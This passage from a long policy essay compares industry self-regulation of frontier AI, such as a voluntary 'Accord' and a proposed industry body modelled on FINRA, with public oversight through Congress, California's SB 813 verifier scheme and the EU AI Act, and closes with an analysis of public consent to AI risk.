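Companies sometimes promise good behaviour to avoid government regulation. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, suspects AI companies of this because she thinks Meta did it. From about 2018, Meta introduced measures to oversee itself, which seemed to her "more intended to forestall government scrutiny". By her account, jury trials have since revealed that the company was concealing evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers.

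Meta's best-known effort at self-regulation was its Oversight Board, which Zuckerberg proposed in 2018. The board can overrule Meta on whether a particular post stays up, but it has no power over the design features that keep teenagers on Instagram, which the states sued over. An outside body can be independent and strict and still lack authority over the practices at issue. The equivalent danger under the Accord is that an auditor checks a filter thoroughly but is not allowed to ask whether the model should be on sale.

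Khan's comparison does not prove that Meta's promises prevented a law, because Congress might not have passed one anyway. Congress has long been reluctant to regulate technology companies, and a bipartisan bill on children's online safety has repeatedly stalled, as Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) recounts.

"Self-Regulation and Social Welfare" (2000), by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, models when companies profit from regulating themselves to head off a law. In the model, companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. The public then decides whether to spend time and money campaigning for a law. If it does, both sides lobby and the government sets a binding standard.

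As an invented example, suppose a strict law would be worth 30 points to the public and a campaign to get it would cost 10. If companies do nothing, people will campaign, because they come out 20 points ahead. If the companies voluntarily adopt measures worth 21 points, the law would add only 9 more, less than the cost of the campaign, so people don't campaign. The companies have then done more than any existing law required, but they have avoided both the stricter standard and the expense of fighting it.

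This leaves the public better off, with 21 points instead of 20. Maxwell and his colleagues found that pre-empting a law can benefit both sides once they count the cost of politics. They also found that American factories cut their toxic releases faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, which suggests companies respond to the threat of a law.

A campaign for a law is worth less to the public if it might fail, so companies can prevent it with weaker voluntary measures. If people in the example had only an even chance of winning the law, voluntary measures worth 11 points would be enough to keep them from campaigning. Trump has threatened to veto any AI bill he disagrees with, according to The Business Times. Such a threat makes a modest promise from companies more effective at preventing a campaign.

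The better result also depends on the public knowing how much the companies' measures are worth. If the measures look worth 21 points but are really worth 5, the public gives up a good law for very little. Factories had to report their toxic releases to the government, but the Accord's signatories don't have to publish their audits, so the public cannot easily tell whether it is getting 21 points or 5.

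Some evidence suggests that the Accord has already taken the place of legislation. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that, on the day of the signing, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, would not commit to writing any law and instead praised the industry's "statement of principles". That doesn't establish the companies' motives, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for binding rules. But the model applies even if the companies are sincere, because a promise made in good faith can still remove the pressure for a law.

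### The law that already applies

Khan argues that AI companies are already subject to a good deal of law, in reply to defenders of self-regulation, who often present the choice as voluntary promises or nothing. Product liability covers defective or dangerous goods, negligence law requires reasonable care, and consumer protection law forbids unfair and deceptive practices. Executives can be personally liable, and criminal law covers the worst conduct. Khan says that several judges have found early lawsuits against AI companies viable, so the claims can go ahead, though the plaintiffs still have to prove them.

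In negligence cases, courts ask whether a developer took reasonable care, even if it never meant its model to break into anything. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, makes a similar point, quoted by Michael Hiltzik in the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI*. When people claim they didn't mean to cause harm, she says, police and prosecutors "don't then shrug and move on".

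An industry also does not have the final say on what counts as reasonable. In 1932 an American appeals court heard a case about two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still found the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could reason the same way about an AI developer that met every standard its rivals had agreed on.

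The main weakness of this body of law is that it usually applies only after someone has been harmed. Hiltzik himself describes how California gold miners washed away hillsides with jets of water until a court order in effect ended the practice in 1884. Stopping the industry required no new statute, but by then the miners had wrecked much of the Sacramento Valley.

The law also has gaps. Courts developed product liability mainly for physical objects, and they have disagreed about whether software is a "product". Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, want Congress to settle the question by classifying AI systems as products. Their bill would be unnecessary if existing law were as clear as Khan suggests.

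Khan wants enforcers to act at once over the summer's hacking incidents, but she doesn't claim that existing law is enough. She also wants Congress to consider compulsory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies. Her argument removes one excuse for self-regulation, because the public would still have some protection without the Accord, but her argument doesn't provide a rule for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

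### When rivals agree

SAFA and the Accord both require competitors to meet and make agreements, and American courts have viewed such agreements with suspicion since the Sherman Act of 1890. Courts generally let rivals set technical standards if the benefits outweigh the harm to competition, but they are much harsher on rivals who agree to fix prices or limit output. A shared test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is probably legal, but a pact between three developers to release nothing new for six months looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

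A good motive may not make such a pact legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous, and held that only Congress could make that exception to antitrust law.

This is why Amodei wants an antitrust exemption for agreements to slow down, and why the companies, according to Austin, call antitrust law the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety. Khan objects that under Amodei's plan the companies would still decide how fast to go, while the government would do little except grant the exemption and try to persuade China to take a similar approach.

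Rivals can also use a safety standard to hurt a competitor. This happened with the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which defenders of private standards like to cite. In 1971 Hydrolevel, a small company that sold a device to shut off a boiler when its water ran low, won an important customer from the leading manufacturer. An executive of that manufacturer sat on the committee that interpreted the code. He helped draft a letter asking the society about devices of Hydrolevel's kind, and the committee's chairman, who worked for another company, prepared a reply implying that they were unsafe. The manufacturer's sales staff used the reply to put customers off Hydrolevel. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society itself liable.

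A similar abuse would be easy to hide in AI. For example, SAFA might require developers to monitor every use of a dangerous model. A company that rents out access to its model can do this, but the maker of an open model cannot, because other people run copies on their own computers. The requirement might be wise, but it would also remove a cheap competitor. Companies that stand to gain from a rule would struggle to convince anyone that they chose it for safety.

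The Accord's signatories agree to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems". Austin calls this "a soft antitrust waiver". The companies can infer from the clause that the administration is unlikely to sue them merely for meeting about safety standards. But a president cannot suspend the Sherman Act by signing a one-page accord, and state attorneys general and injured competitors can still sue. The clause doesn't cover agreed pauses, release dates, or rules that keep rivals out. As Austin points out, the administration can approve of the coordination it likes and still threaten to punish the rest.

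A 2004 act of Congress already reduces the damages a standards body faces if it loses an antitrust case, provided that the body notifies the government of its work and has open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. The act does not protect the body's member companies. SAFA might qualify if it gave a real voice to the smaller and open-model developers who fear it.

A public rule avoids much of this trouble. If Congress orders every developer to wait 45 days before a release, the companies have made no agreement with each other, and each knows that its rivals must also wait. This addresses the fear of being overtaken that Hassabis described, which no voluntary scheme can address as well without an exemption.

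### Whether Congress can do it

On the day of the Accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. According to Roll Call, the board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would give it access to new models at least 45 days before release, adopt safety plans, and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

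Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote, but a single objection stops it. Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state AI laws, and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner".

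His last complaint has some merit. The bill did not have a number yet, and a law the Senate passes without debate or a vote has a weaker claim to represent anybody. But the slower route wasn't working either. That morning, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had reported doubts that senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

Cruz was working on his own bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican leader. In Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, Warner called an earlier draft "well-intentioned" but said much of it concerned reports after an incident. Warner's own position had become stricter over the summer. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) shows that the bill he introduced in July made testing compulsory but left incident reporting voluntary.

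Republicans have also blocked each other's bills. On 16 September, Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked a bill from John Kennedy of Louisiana that would have required every advanced model to have an emergency off switch. Paul objected that an open-ended rule might even cover software that checks prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The table draws on Roll Call and Anews for the blocked bills, and on Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) for the others.

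| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Who could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Warner's safety board bill (blocked) | Give access before release, adopt safety plans, report incidents | A board in the Commerce Department |
| Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act (blocked) | Build in an off switch | The companies themselves |
| FRONTIER Act | Report incidents, undergo independent audits, keep assessing safety | The commerce secretary, who could suspend a model by emergency order |
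| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Release no superintelligence, and pause advanced development until an agency exists | A new federal agency |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to shut systems down | The homeland security secretary, after certain catastrophes |

The FRONTIER Act probably comes closest to making the Accord's promises compulsory. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in June, and it has sponsors from both parties. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may go ahead without him. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. That matters because a mild federal law that cancelled stricter state laws could leave the public with less protection than before.

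Congress had not settled on a bill by early December. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on the core ideas or on whether to override the states. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but their 56 senators are four short of the 60 votes that most bills need in practice. Neither majority is large enough to override a veto alone.

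So the charge that legislatures are slow is plainly true of Congress, although it can act fast in an emergency, as it did during the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid pandemic. Warner's explanation is that "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment". That moment could come too late if the danger is irreversible.

Slowness is a stronger objection to having legislators write the tests than to public authority in general. Congress can impose a duty once and give a specialist body the power to update details such as benchmarks, which is how Warner's board would work. The same is true of a lack of expertise, since a public body can hire engineers or buy their help if Congress gives it enough money.

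Capture is a more serious problem. Industries often ask for regulation and then try to choose the regulator. Hiltzik recalls that Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency tycoon, wanted the Commodity Futures Trading Commission to oversee digital assets, and thinks he favored it because it had too little money and too much to do. In June OpenAI proposed CAISI, the government's small testing office, as the main federal overseer of AI. Hiltzik fears that the industry would dominate it, because nearly every AI company belongs to a consortium on AI standards run by CAISI's parent agency.

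The Commerce Department would host Warner's board and hold the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers. According to Lau and colleagues, House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. The department says it followed proper procedure in the case that drew most of the criticism. In November, Trump lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. An agency under Lutnick and Trump might be slow to suspend a signatory's model.

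But capture is hardly a reason to prefer SAFA, since the companies it is meant to check will found and pay for it. Lawmakers can question a commerce secretary under oath, cut his budget or move the board out of his department. It would be sensible to put the board outside Commerce from the start, with fixed terms for its members and a ban on holding shares in the companies they supervise. The board could still rely on private specialists for much of the testing. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) likewise allows self-regulatory bodies a narrow role, as long as they do not replace public oversight.

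## The case for private oversight under a public supervisor

Warner's proposed safety board could hire private specialists to test models. Defenders of private oversight would give such specialists a larger role, writing the detailed rules for frontier developers and inspecting the developers. Under this arrangement, called co-regulation, a public authority would have to license the specialists, approve their rules and be able to step in when they fail.

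### Persuasion first, with a sanction in reserve

One of the two main theories behind this position starts from the question of whether inspectors should trust companies or punish them. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that an inspector who always does one or the other will fail. Well-meaning companies come to resent an inspector who fines them for every slip, and they start hiding their mistakes. Companies that mean to cheat take advantage of an inspector who only gives advice.

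Ayres and Braithwaite therefore arranged sanctions in a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If the company doesn't respond, the regulator escalates to a warning letter, then a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally revocation. Once the company cooperates, the regulator moves back down. The reasoning comes from the theory of repeated games, in which a player who will face the same opponent many times can lose more than it gains by cheating once. Most cases should end near the base, but only because the company knows the regulator can impose the sanctions at the top. At Peach Bottom, INPO stayed near the base for years, and the managers left only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had closed the plant.

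American policy on frontier AI has tools at the top and bottom of this pyramid but few in between. Under the Accord, officials can only encourage the signatories. The export-control order that froze Anthropic's models in June was close to the top. An official who found a sloppy audit would want something in the middle, such as a formal warning or a modest fine.

The book also describes "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own safety rules and a public agency approves them and can punish violations. The company's compliance staff must tell the agency if managers overrule their findings. The Accord's internal teams do similar work, but nobody outside the company is entitled to hear from them.

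The enforcement pyramid works best when small failures come before large ones, because they give the regulator something to respond to. An inspector will usually have several chances to escalate before a poorly ventilated coal mine explodes, but a regulator overseeing a frontier developer might not. For the most serious dangers, the regulator would have to start with something much stronger than persuasion, perhaps a required test before release, and the theory gives less guidance about how strong that first step should be.

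### A market in regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026) describe two problems they see in *Regulatory Markets*. The first, the "technical deficit", is that legislatures and agencies lack the skill to turn their aims into technical requirements quickly. The second, the "democratic deficit", is that if governments leave this job to industry, private companies end up making choices about values that should be made by officials who answer to voters. Gillian Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in the rules it would face.

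Regulatory markets divide oversight between a government and private regulators. The government decides what regulation must achieve, for instance that hiring software should not put any group at an unjustified disadvantage. Private regulators compete for licences by showing that their methods achieve this. An employer that uses hiring software must buy the services of a licensed regulator but may choose which one. The government audits the regulators and can take a licence away. Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the first version of the proposal, treats the government's control over outcomes as a key difference from self-regulation.

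Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will produce better tools as well as lower prices. A private regulator of banks might build software that continuously samples transactions and checks how the banks' own AI behaves. Hadfield and Clark think a public agency is unlikely to develop such software. The policy writer Dean Ball makes a related argument in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He expects AI agents to let small teams do far more regulatory work than they can today, and he wants private bodies to compete to find out how.

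Private oversight under a public supervisor depends on the government being able to tell a good private regulator from a bad one. For hiring software, the government can count who gets hired. Counting disasters is much less informative because they are rare. Suppose a government wants each frontier model to have at most a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a year, and a careless regulator lets the chance rise to 5 per cent. If that regulator oversees ten models whose risks are independent, it still has about a 60 per cent chance of a year with no disaster (0.95^10). A regulator that just meets the target has about a 90 per cent chance. A year without a disaster is therefore weak evidence that a regulator is good. The careless regulator is also probably quicker and cheaper, which gives developers a reason to choose it.

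A government could avoid part of this problem by testing the regulators directly. Its engineers could plant a flaw in a model, give the model to each regulator, and see which ones find it, much as officials test airport screeners by trying to smuggle dummy weapons past them. This would measure how well regulators find known kinds of flaw, but not unknown ones, and the government would need good engineers of its own. An earlier version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), concedes that governments would have to develop "novel licensing systems" and might make costly mistakes in the process.

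### How FINRA works

Hassabis and SAFA's planners both took FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, as their model. Self-regulation by American brokers rested on a law as well as their own agreement. In 1938 Congress allowed associations of brokers to regulate their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the brokers set up FINRA's main predecessor the following year.

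Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to join a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. A firm that dislikes a ruling therefore cannot resign and keep trading, and expulsion usually puts it out of business.

FINRA drafts the rules but must send nearly all of them to the SEC. The SEC publishes each proposal, takes comments and approves it only if it is consistent with the securities laws, a process that can take up to 240 days. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's existing rules without FINRA's consent.

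When FINRA suspects a breach, its enforcement staff bring a complaint before a panel, which normally consists of a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it. A firm that loses can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, which can cancel or reduce the penalty, and finally to a federal appeals court. The SEC can also inspect FINRA and suspend or revoke its registration.

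The details for SAFA in the table come from Stan and Austin, and its founders may still change them.

| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal statute and registration with the SEC | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokers who deal with the public | No law requires any developer to join |
| Money | Fees and fines from the firms it regulates | The AI companies |
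| Rules | FINRA drafts them; the SEC approves and can change them | SAFA sets standards for testing, incident reports and auditors; no public body approves them |
| Discipline | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the industry | Not set out |
| Appeal | To the SEC, then a federal court | None described |

Austin argues that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it. That is right about FINRA's power, since fines wouldn't deter firms that were free to leave. But supervision doesn't guarantee that either body will do its job. FINRA and its predecessor oversaw Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for decades, and the SEC received detailed complaints about him from 1992 onwards. Neither uncovered his fraud, which came to light when he confessed to his sons in December 2008.

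### Whether a private body may use public power

American constitutional law limits how much government power Congress can give to a private body. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set hours and wages for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme in which coal producers proposed minimum prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. Courts have read these cases to mean that a private body may help regulate an industry if it remains subordinate to a public one.

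The constitutionality of private oversight can depend on how much power the public supervisor has over the rules. Congress put a private authority in charge of safety in horse racing, under the Federal Trade Commission. The commission could reject the authority's rules only if they conflicted with the statute, and could not rewrite them as it saw fit. In 2022 a federal appeals court held the scheme unconstitutional for that reason, and within weeks Congress gave the commission the power to rewrite the rules.

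The brokerage firm Alpine Securities has made the best-known recent challenge to FINRA. FINRA accused the firm in 2019 of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets, and a FINRA panel ruled against it in March 2022. In April 2023, while Alpine was appealing that ruling within FINRA, FINRA started a faster proceeding to expel it. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, FINRA said Alpine had violated a cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times and had charged over $4 million in improper fees.

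If the accusations were true, customers needed protection quickly, but the fast proceeding would have put Alpine out of business before the SEC had looked at the case. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one that FINRA could not expel Alpine before SEC review, because Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that such review was required. The court left Alpine's larger claims undecided, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA’s Constitutionality* (2024) explains. Judge Justin Walker, who wanted to go further, thought FINRA was probably a private body using significant executive power without the control that the Constitution requires.

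The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal on 2 June 2025. Cahill's *Supreme Court Declines to Review Alpine Securities Challenge* (2025) reports that FINRA proposed new rules the same day to give firms more time to seek SEC review. An expedited expulsion now has to wait for that review. The Trump administration had opposed the appeal on the ground that the case had reached the Court too early, but it did not defend FINRA's structure, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*.

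Alpine then lost in the trial court. On 23 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed*, 2026), Judge Beryl Howell found for FINRA on seven of the eight claims and held that she had no jurisdiction over the eighth, which concerned the right to a jury trial. She treated FINRA as a private body that the SEC controls closely enough. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* quotes her as writing that the SEC "retains 'plenary power'" over FINRA's rules and how FINRA applies them. Alpine's lawyer promised another appeal.

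Other brokers have also challenged FINRA's authority. One firm owner argued that FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered with it. A different appeals court ruled against him in 2026, but the judges raised doubts about penalties that no jury had considered (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026)). In October another broker asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to FINRA's in-house fines (Corso, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (2026)).

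The disagreement is mostly about whether a public body supervises enough if it acts only at the end. New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) argues that it does not, because the SEC gives FINRA's investigators almost no direction while they work. The alliance campaigns against the power of federal agencies and would welcome a loss for FINRA, but a lawyer for other brokers makes a more specific complaint in Financial Planning's report. He says the SEC's review is "symbolic at best" because it relies on a record produced by FINRA's own procedures. An AI supervisor would have the same problem if it saw only what a private inspector had chosen to write down, so it would need to be able to retest the model.

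SAFA largely avoids the constitutional problem for now because it has no public power. If Congress made membership compulsory and let SAFA block a release, it would have to put SAFA under a public body that could change SAFA's rules and review its decisions. The constitutional rule is about the separation of powers, but here it leads to the same conclusion as the argument about legitimacy. The more a private body can do to people who never agreed to obey it, the more control the public should have over it.

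### California's voluntary licence

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, is an early attempt to put private oversight of AI into law. The bill was originally stronger. Senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 version would have had the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. According to the law firm Pillsbury, certification would have given developers a defence against some civil claims. A later version would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The signed law includes neither the defence nor the commission.

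The remaining provisions set up a system for recognising auditors. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). An applicant must describe its qualifications and the tests it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and stays free of control by the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for instance after misrepresentation in an audit report.

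The law does not require any developer to hire an IVO, and it creates no liability merely for failing to meet one of its standards. If somebody sues over harm from a model, an audit of the developer under those standards is relevant but "not conclusive". That seems a sensible compromise, because a careful developer gets some credit in court and a victim can still show that the audit missed something obvious.

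California's law keeps the licensing in Hadfield and Clark's scheme but drops the two requirements that gave it force, that AI models achieve outcomes set by the government and that developers buy the service. The state can disqualify a bad inspector, but this law gives it no power to act on inspectors' findings.

The rules on participation are also lopsided. The agency must convene working groups on standards that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must consult consumer, labour and civil society groups only "as appropriate", so California could invite them to every meeting, but they have no right to attend. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a stronger arrangement, "tripartism", in which public interest groups would have the same information as the regulator, a seat at the negotiations and the power to sue when the regulator fails to act. An industry would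 then have to capture both the regulator and the groups.

Connecticut arguably acted before California, although McNerney's announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls California's framework the first in the nation. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a Connecticut law from the spring of 2026 that lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs in a pilot. Their certificates, too, would help a company in court without protecting it completely.

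### Europe's optional code and compulsory duties

The European Union instead began with duties that a company cannot decline. Its AI Act of 2024 applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most capable models, which the act presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These providers must test their models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

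These duties are broad and could leave a company unsure how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets this out in detail. The EU's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and about a thousand companies, academics, campaigners and others took part. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained that the model developers had privileged access. Even so, the companies could comment on the text but did not control its final wording, and the European Commission then had to judge whether the code was adequate.

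A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the act, while one that refuses must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. Meta refused in July 2025, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The act still applies to both companies. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

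This makes refusing the code very different from refusing to sign the Accord. Amazon and Microsoft gave up nothing enforceable when they stayed out of the Accord, whereas Meta, by refusing the code, had to prove that its own methods were good enough. The choice also helps the public, because a company can use its own method if it is better than the code's.

The code still leaves developers considerable discretion. Each signatory to the safety chapter writes its own framework, including its criteria for acceptable risk, and the AI Office assesses the result. Signatories must normally bring in independent outside evaluators, but not if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they search properly and find nobody qualified. The company therefore proposes the standard it must meet, but under the code, unlike the Accord, an official can say that the standard is too low.

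### Borrowed authority and lost time

Supporters of direct public regulation worry that a state licence will make industry rules look more like government rules than they are. SB 813 tries to prevent this by requiring a notice that the state does not endorse any AI system. But companies will advertise that a state-designated body has checked their models, and few customers will read the notice. If that body used weak tests, the public would be safer with no certificate, because people would know to be careful.

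AI Frontiers adds that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that developers still pay but no longer choose, with a publicly accountable body approving the budget and fees of a common fund. That would help with leniency, but it would not settle who decides what counts as safe enough. If the supervisor merely approves the industry's answer, it leaves to industry the decision that most needs public authority.

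Defenders of self-regulation complain instead that a public supervisor will delay urgent work. They can point to California, which may not have criteria for inspectors until 2028, while the Accord's signatories agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026. They can also point to FINRA cases, which can last far longer than a frontier model stays current. The New Civil Liberties Alliance describes the case of Frank Black, a North Carolina broker who spent ten years in proceedings before FINRA and the SEC over sanctions of a little more than $70,000.

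The delay depends partly on how the approval process is designed. Securities law lets some of FINRA's less contentious rules take effect as soon as it files them, and gives the SEC 60 days to suspend them. An AI body could introduce new tests the same way, which would allow the quarterly revisions Hassabis wanted, while changes to the acceptable level of risk would go through slower public approval. A temporary order could likewise block a dangerous release immediately, with a review within days. Alpine's case suggests that an American court would closely scrutinize such an order if it could ruin a company, so the review would have to be both quick and substantive.

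Private oversight, however, still depends on Congress. The FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers, is stalled along with the other bills. Even promoters of private oversight accept that a market needs a government behind it. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman write that private governance cannot do what only government can. Freedman works for Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813.

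The supervisor might also be reluctant to act, for example if the commerce secretary is close to the companies. In that case a licensed private inspector may be more useful than a team inside the department, because the secretary cannot reassign the inspector's staff. If the law required the inspector to publish its main findings, the secretary would have to overrule them in public and give reasons that a court or congressional committee could examine. Under SB 813, an IVO must send the state an annual report on its methods, funding and conflicts of interest, but the report need not include what it found in any particular model.

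## Whether the public has consented, and what would count as consent

The public will bear whatever risk remains, no matter who supervises frontier developers. Each side in the argument tends to claim that the public agrees with it, and people who make this claim often confuse two kinds of consent.

The six signatories consented to follow the Accord's rules when they signed it, but nobody asked the public to consent to the remaining risk. The villagers below the ski slope had a similar complaint, because the skiers could agree to obey their guide but could not accept the danger of an avalanche on the village's behalf. The six signatures are a reason for Google to keep the Accord, but they are not a reason for anyone else to accept the danger that remains when Google keeps it.

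Requiring every person's agreement would be too strict, though. Each driver puts pedestrians at some risk, and if every pedestrian had a veto, nobody could drive. Medical researchers can ask each volunteer for consent because anyone who refuses stays out of the trial, but nobody can opt out of the risk of a cyberattack on the power grid. People must either consent to that kind of risk together, through some institution, or have their consent inferred from what they do.

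### Express, tacit and hypothetical consent

In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke held that nobody comes under political power without consenting to it. He knew that few people consent expressly, by an oath or a signature, so he tried to infer tacit consent from what they do. In his view, anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory consents to obey its laws while there, even someone who is only travelling on the highway.

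Chatbot users give express consent when they click to accept the company's terms of service. Few read the terms, and even a careful reader is agreeing only to her own dealings with the company. She can accept the risk that the chatbot gives her bad advice, but she can't accept, on behalf of hospital patients, the risk that a criminal uses the same model to attack their hospital.

Tacit consent looks more promising, because many people use chatbots every day without protest. But the American philosopher A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), set out demanding conditions for silence to count as consent. In his example, a company chairman tells the board that he is moving a meeting to Tuesday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. Their silence counts as consent because they know he is asking for it, and they know how and until when they can object. Objecting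 is also easy and would not seriously harm them. Simmons thought that residents of a country rarely face such conditions, and that Locke had confused consenting to a government with benefiting from it.

Someone who keeps using ChatGPT is in a similar position to Simmons's residents. OpenAI has not told her that continued use will count as approval of its risk limits, or given her a deadline for objecting. Cancelling her subscription in protest would not make her any less exposed to a dangerous model.

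Living where companies deploy AI is even weaker evidence of consent. In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), David Hume mocked the idea that a poor peasant consents to his government by not emigrating. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. With enough money, the peasant could have emigrated, but moving to a country where nobody sells an AI model doesn't remove the risk, because a cyberattack that uses the model can still reach a hospital there.

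Defenders can fall back on hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if they were reasonable and well informed. Sam Altman's remark that the world should accept some bad things in return for AI's benefits is roughly this argument. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". That goes slightly too far, because most people think a surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would almost certainly have agreed. But the surgeon can't ask the patient and can be fairly sure of her answer. Neither is true of the public, who can be asked and who disagree about how much danger they would accept for new medicines or cheaper software. A developer with a good argument for saying yes can present it to the public and ask for their consent.

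### What a president can agree to

Trump's election gives his signature on the Accord some authority, since American voters chose him to exercise presidential powers and he doesn't need their approval each time. But those powers have limits. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to do it.

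Trump needed no special power to sign the Accord, since it doesn't require anyone to do anything. For the same reason, his signature gave the companies no new permission. It did not set a level of danger that the public must accept, and a president could not do that alone. Locke thought that even legislators could not hand their law-making power to others, because they hold it on trust from the people. By that reasoning, a president, who never had that power, could not give it to six companies.

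Courts sometimes count it in a president's favour that Congress has gone along with a policy. In 1981 the Supreme Court let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long tolerated similar settlements. A defender might answer that Congress has gone along with the Accord too. But the Accord was barely two months old in early December, and members of Congress had several rival bills before them. Those bills are like objections from the board in Simmons's example.

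The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 67 per cent of American adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in late September. This disapproval makes it hard to argue that he was only signing what the public already wanted, although it doesn't remove his authority.

An American president also cannot consent for people abroad. *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (Eunews, 2026), an essay from the European citizens' movement Eumans, objects that "a handful of companies and two governments" set almost all the terms on which AI develops.

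### What the midterms can show

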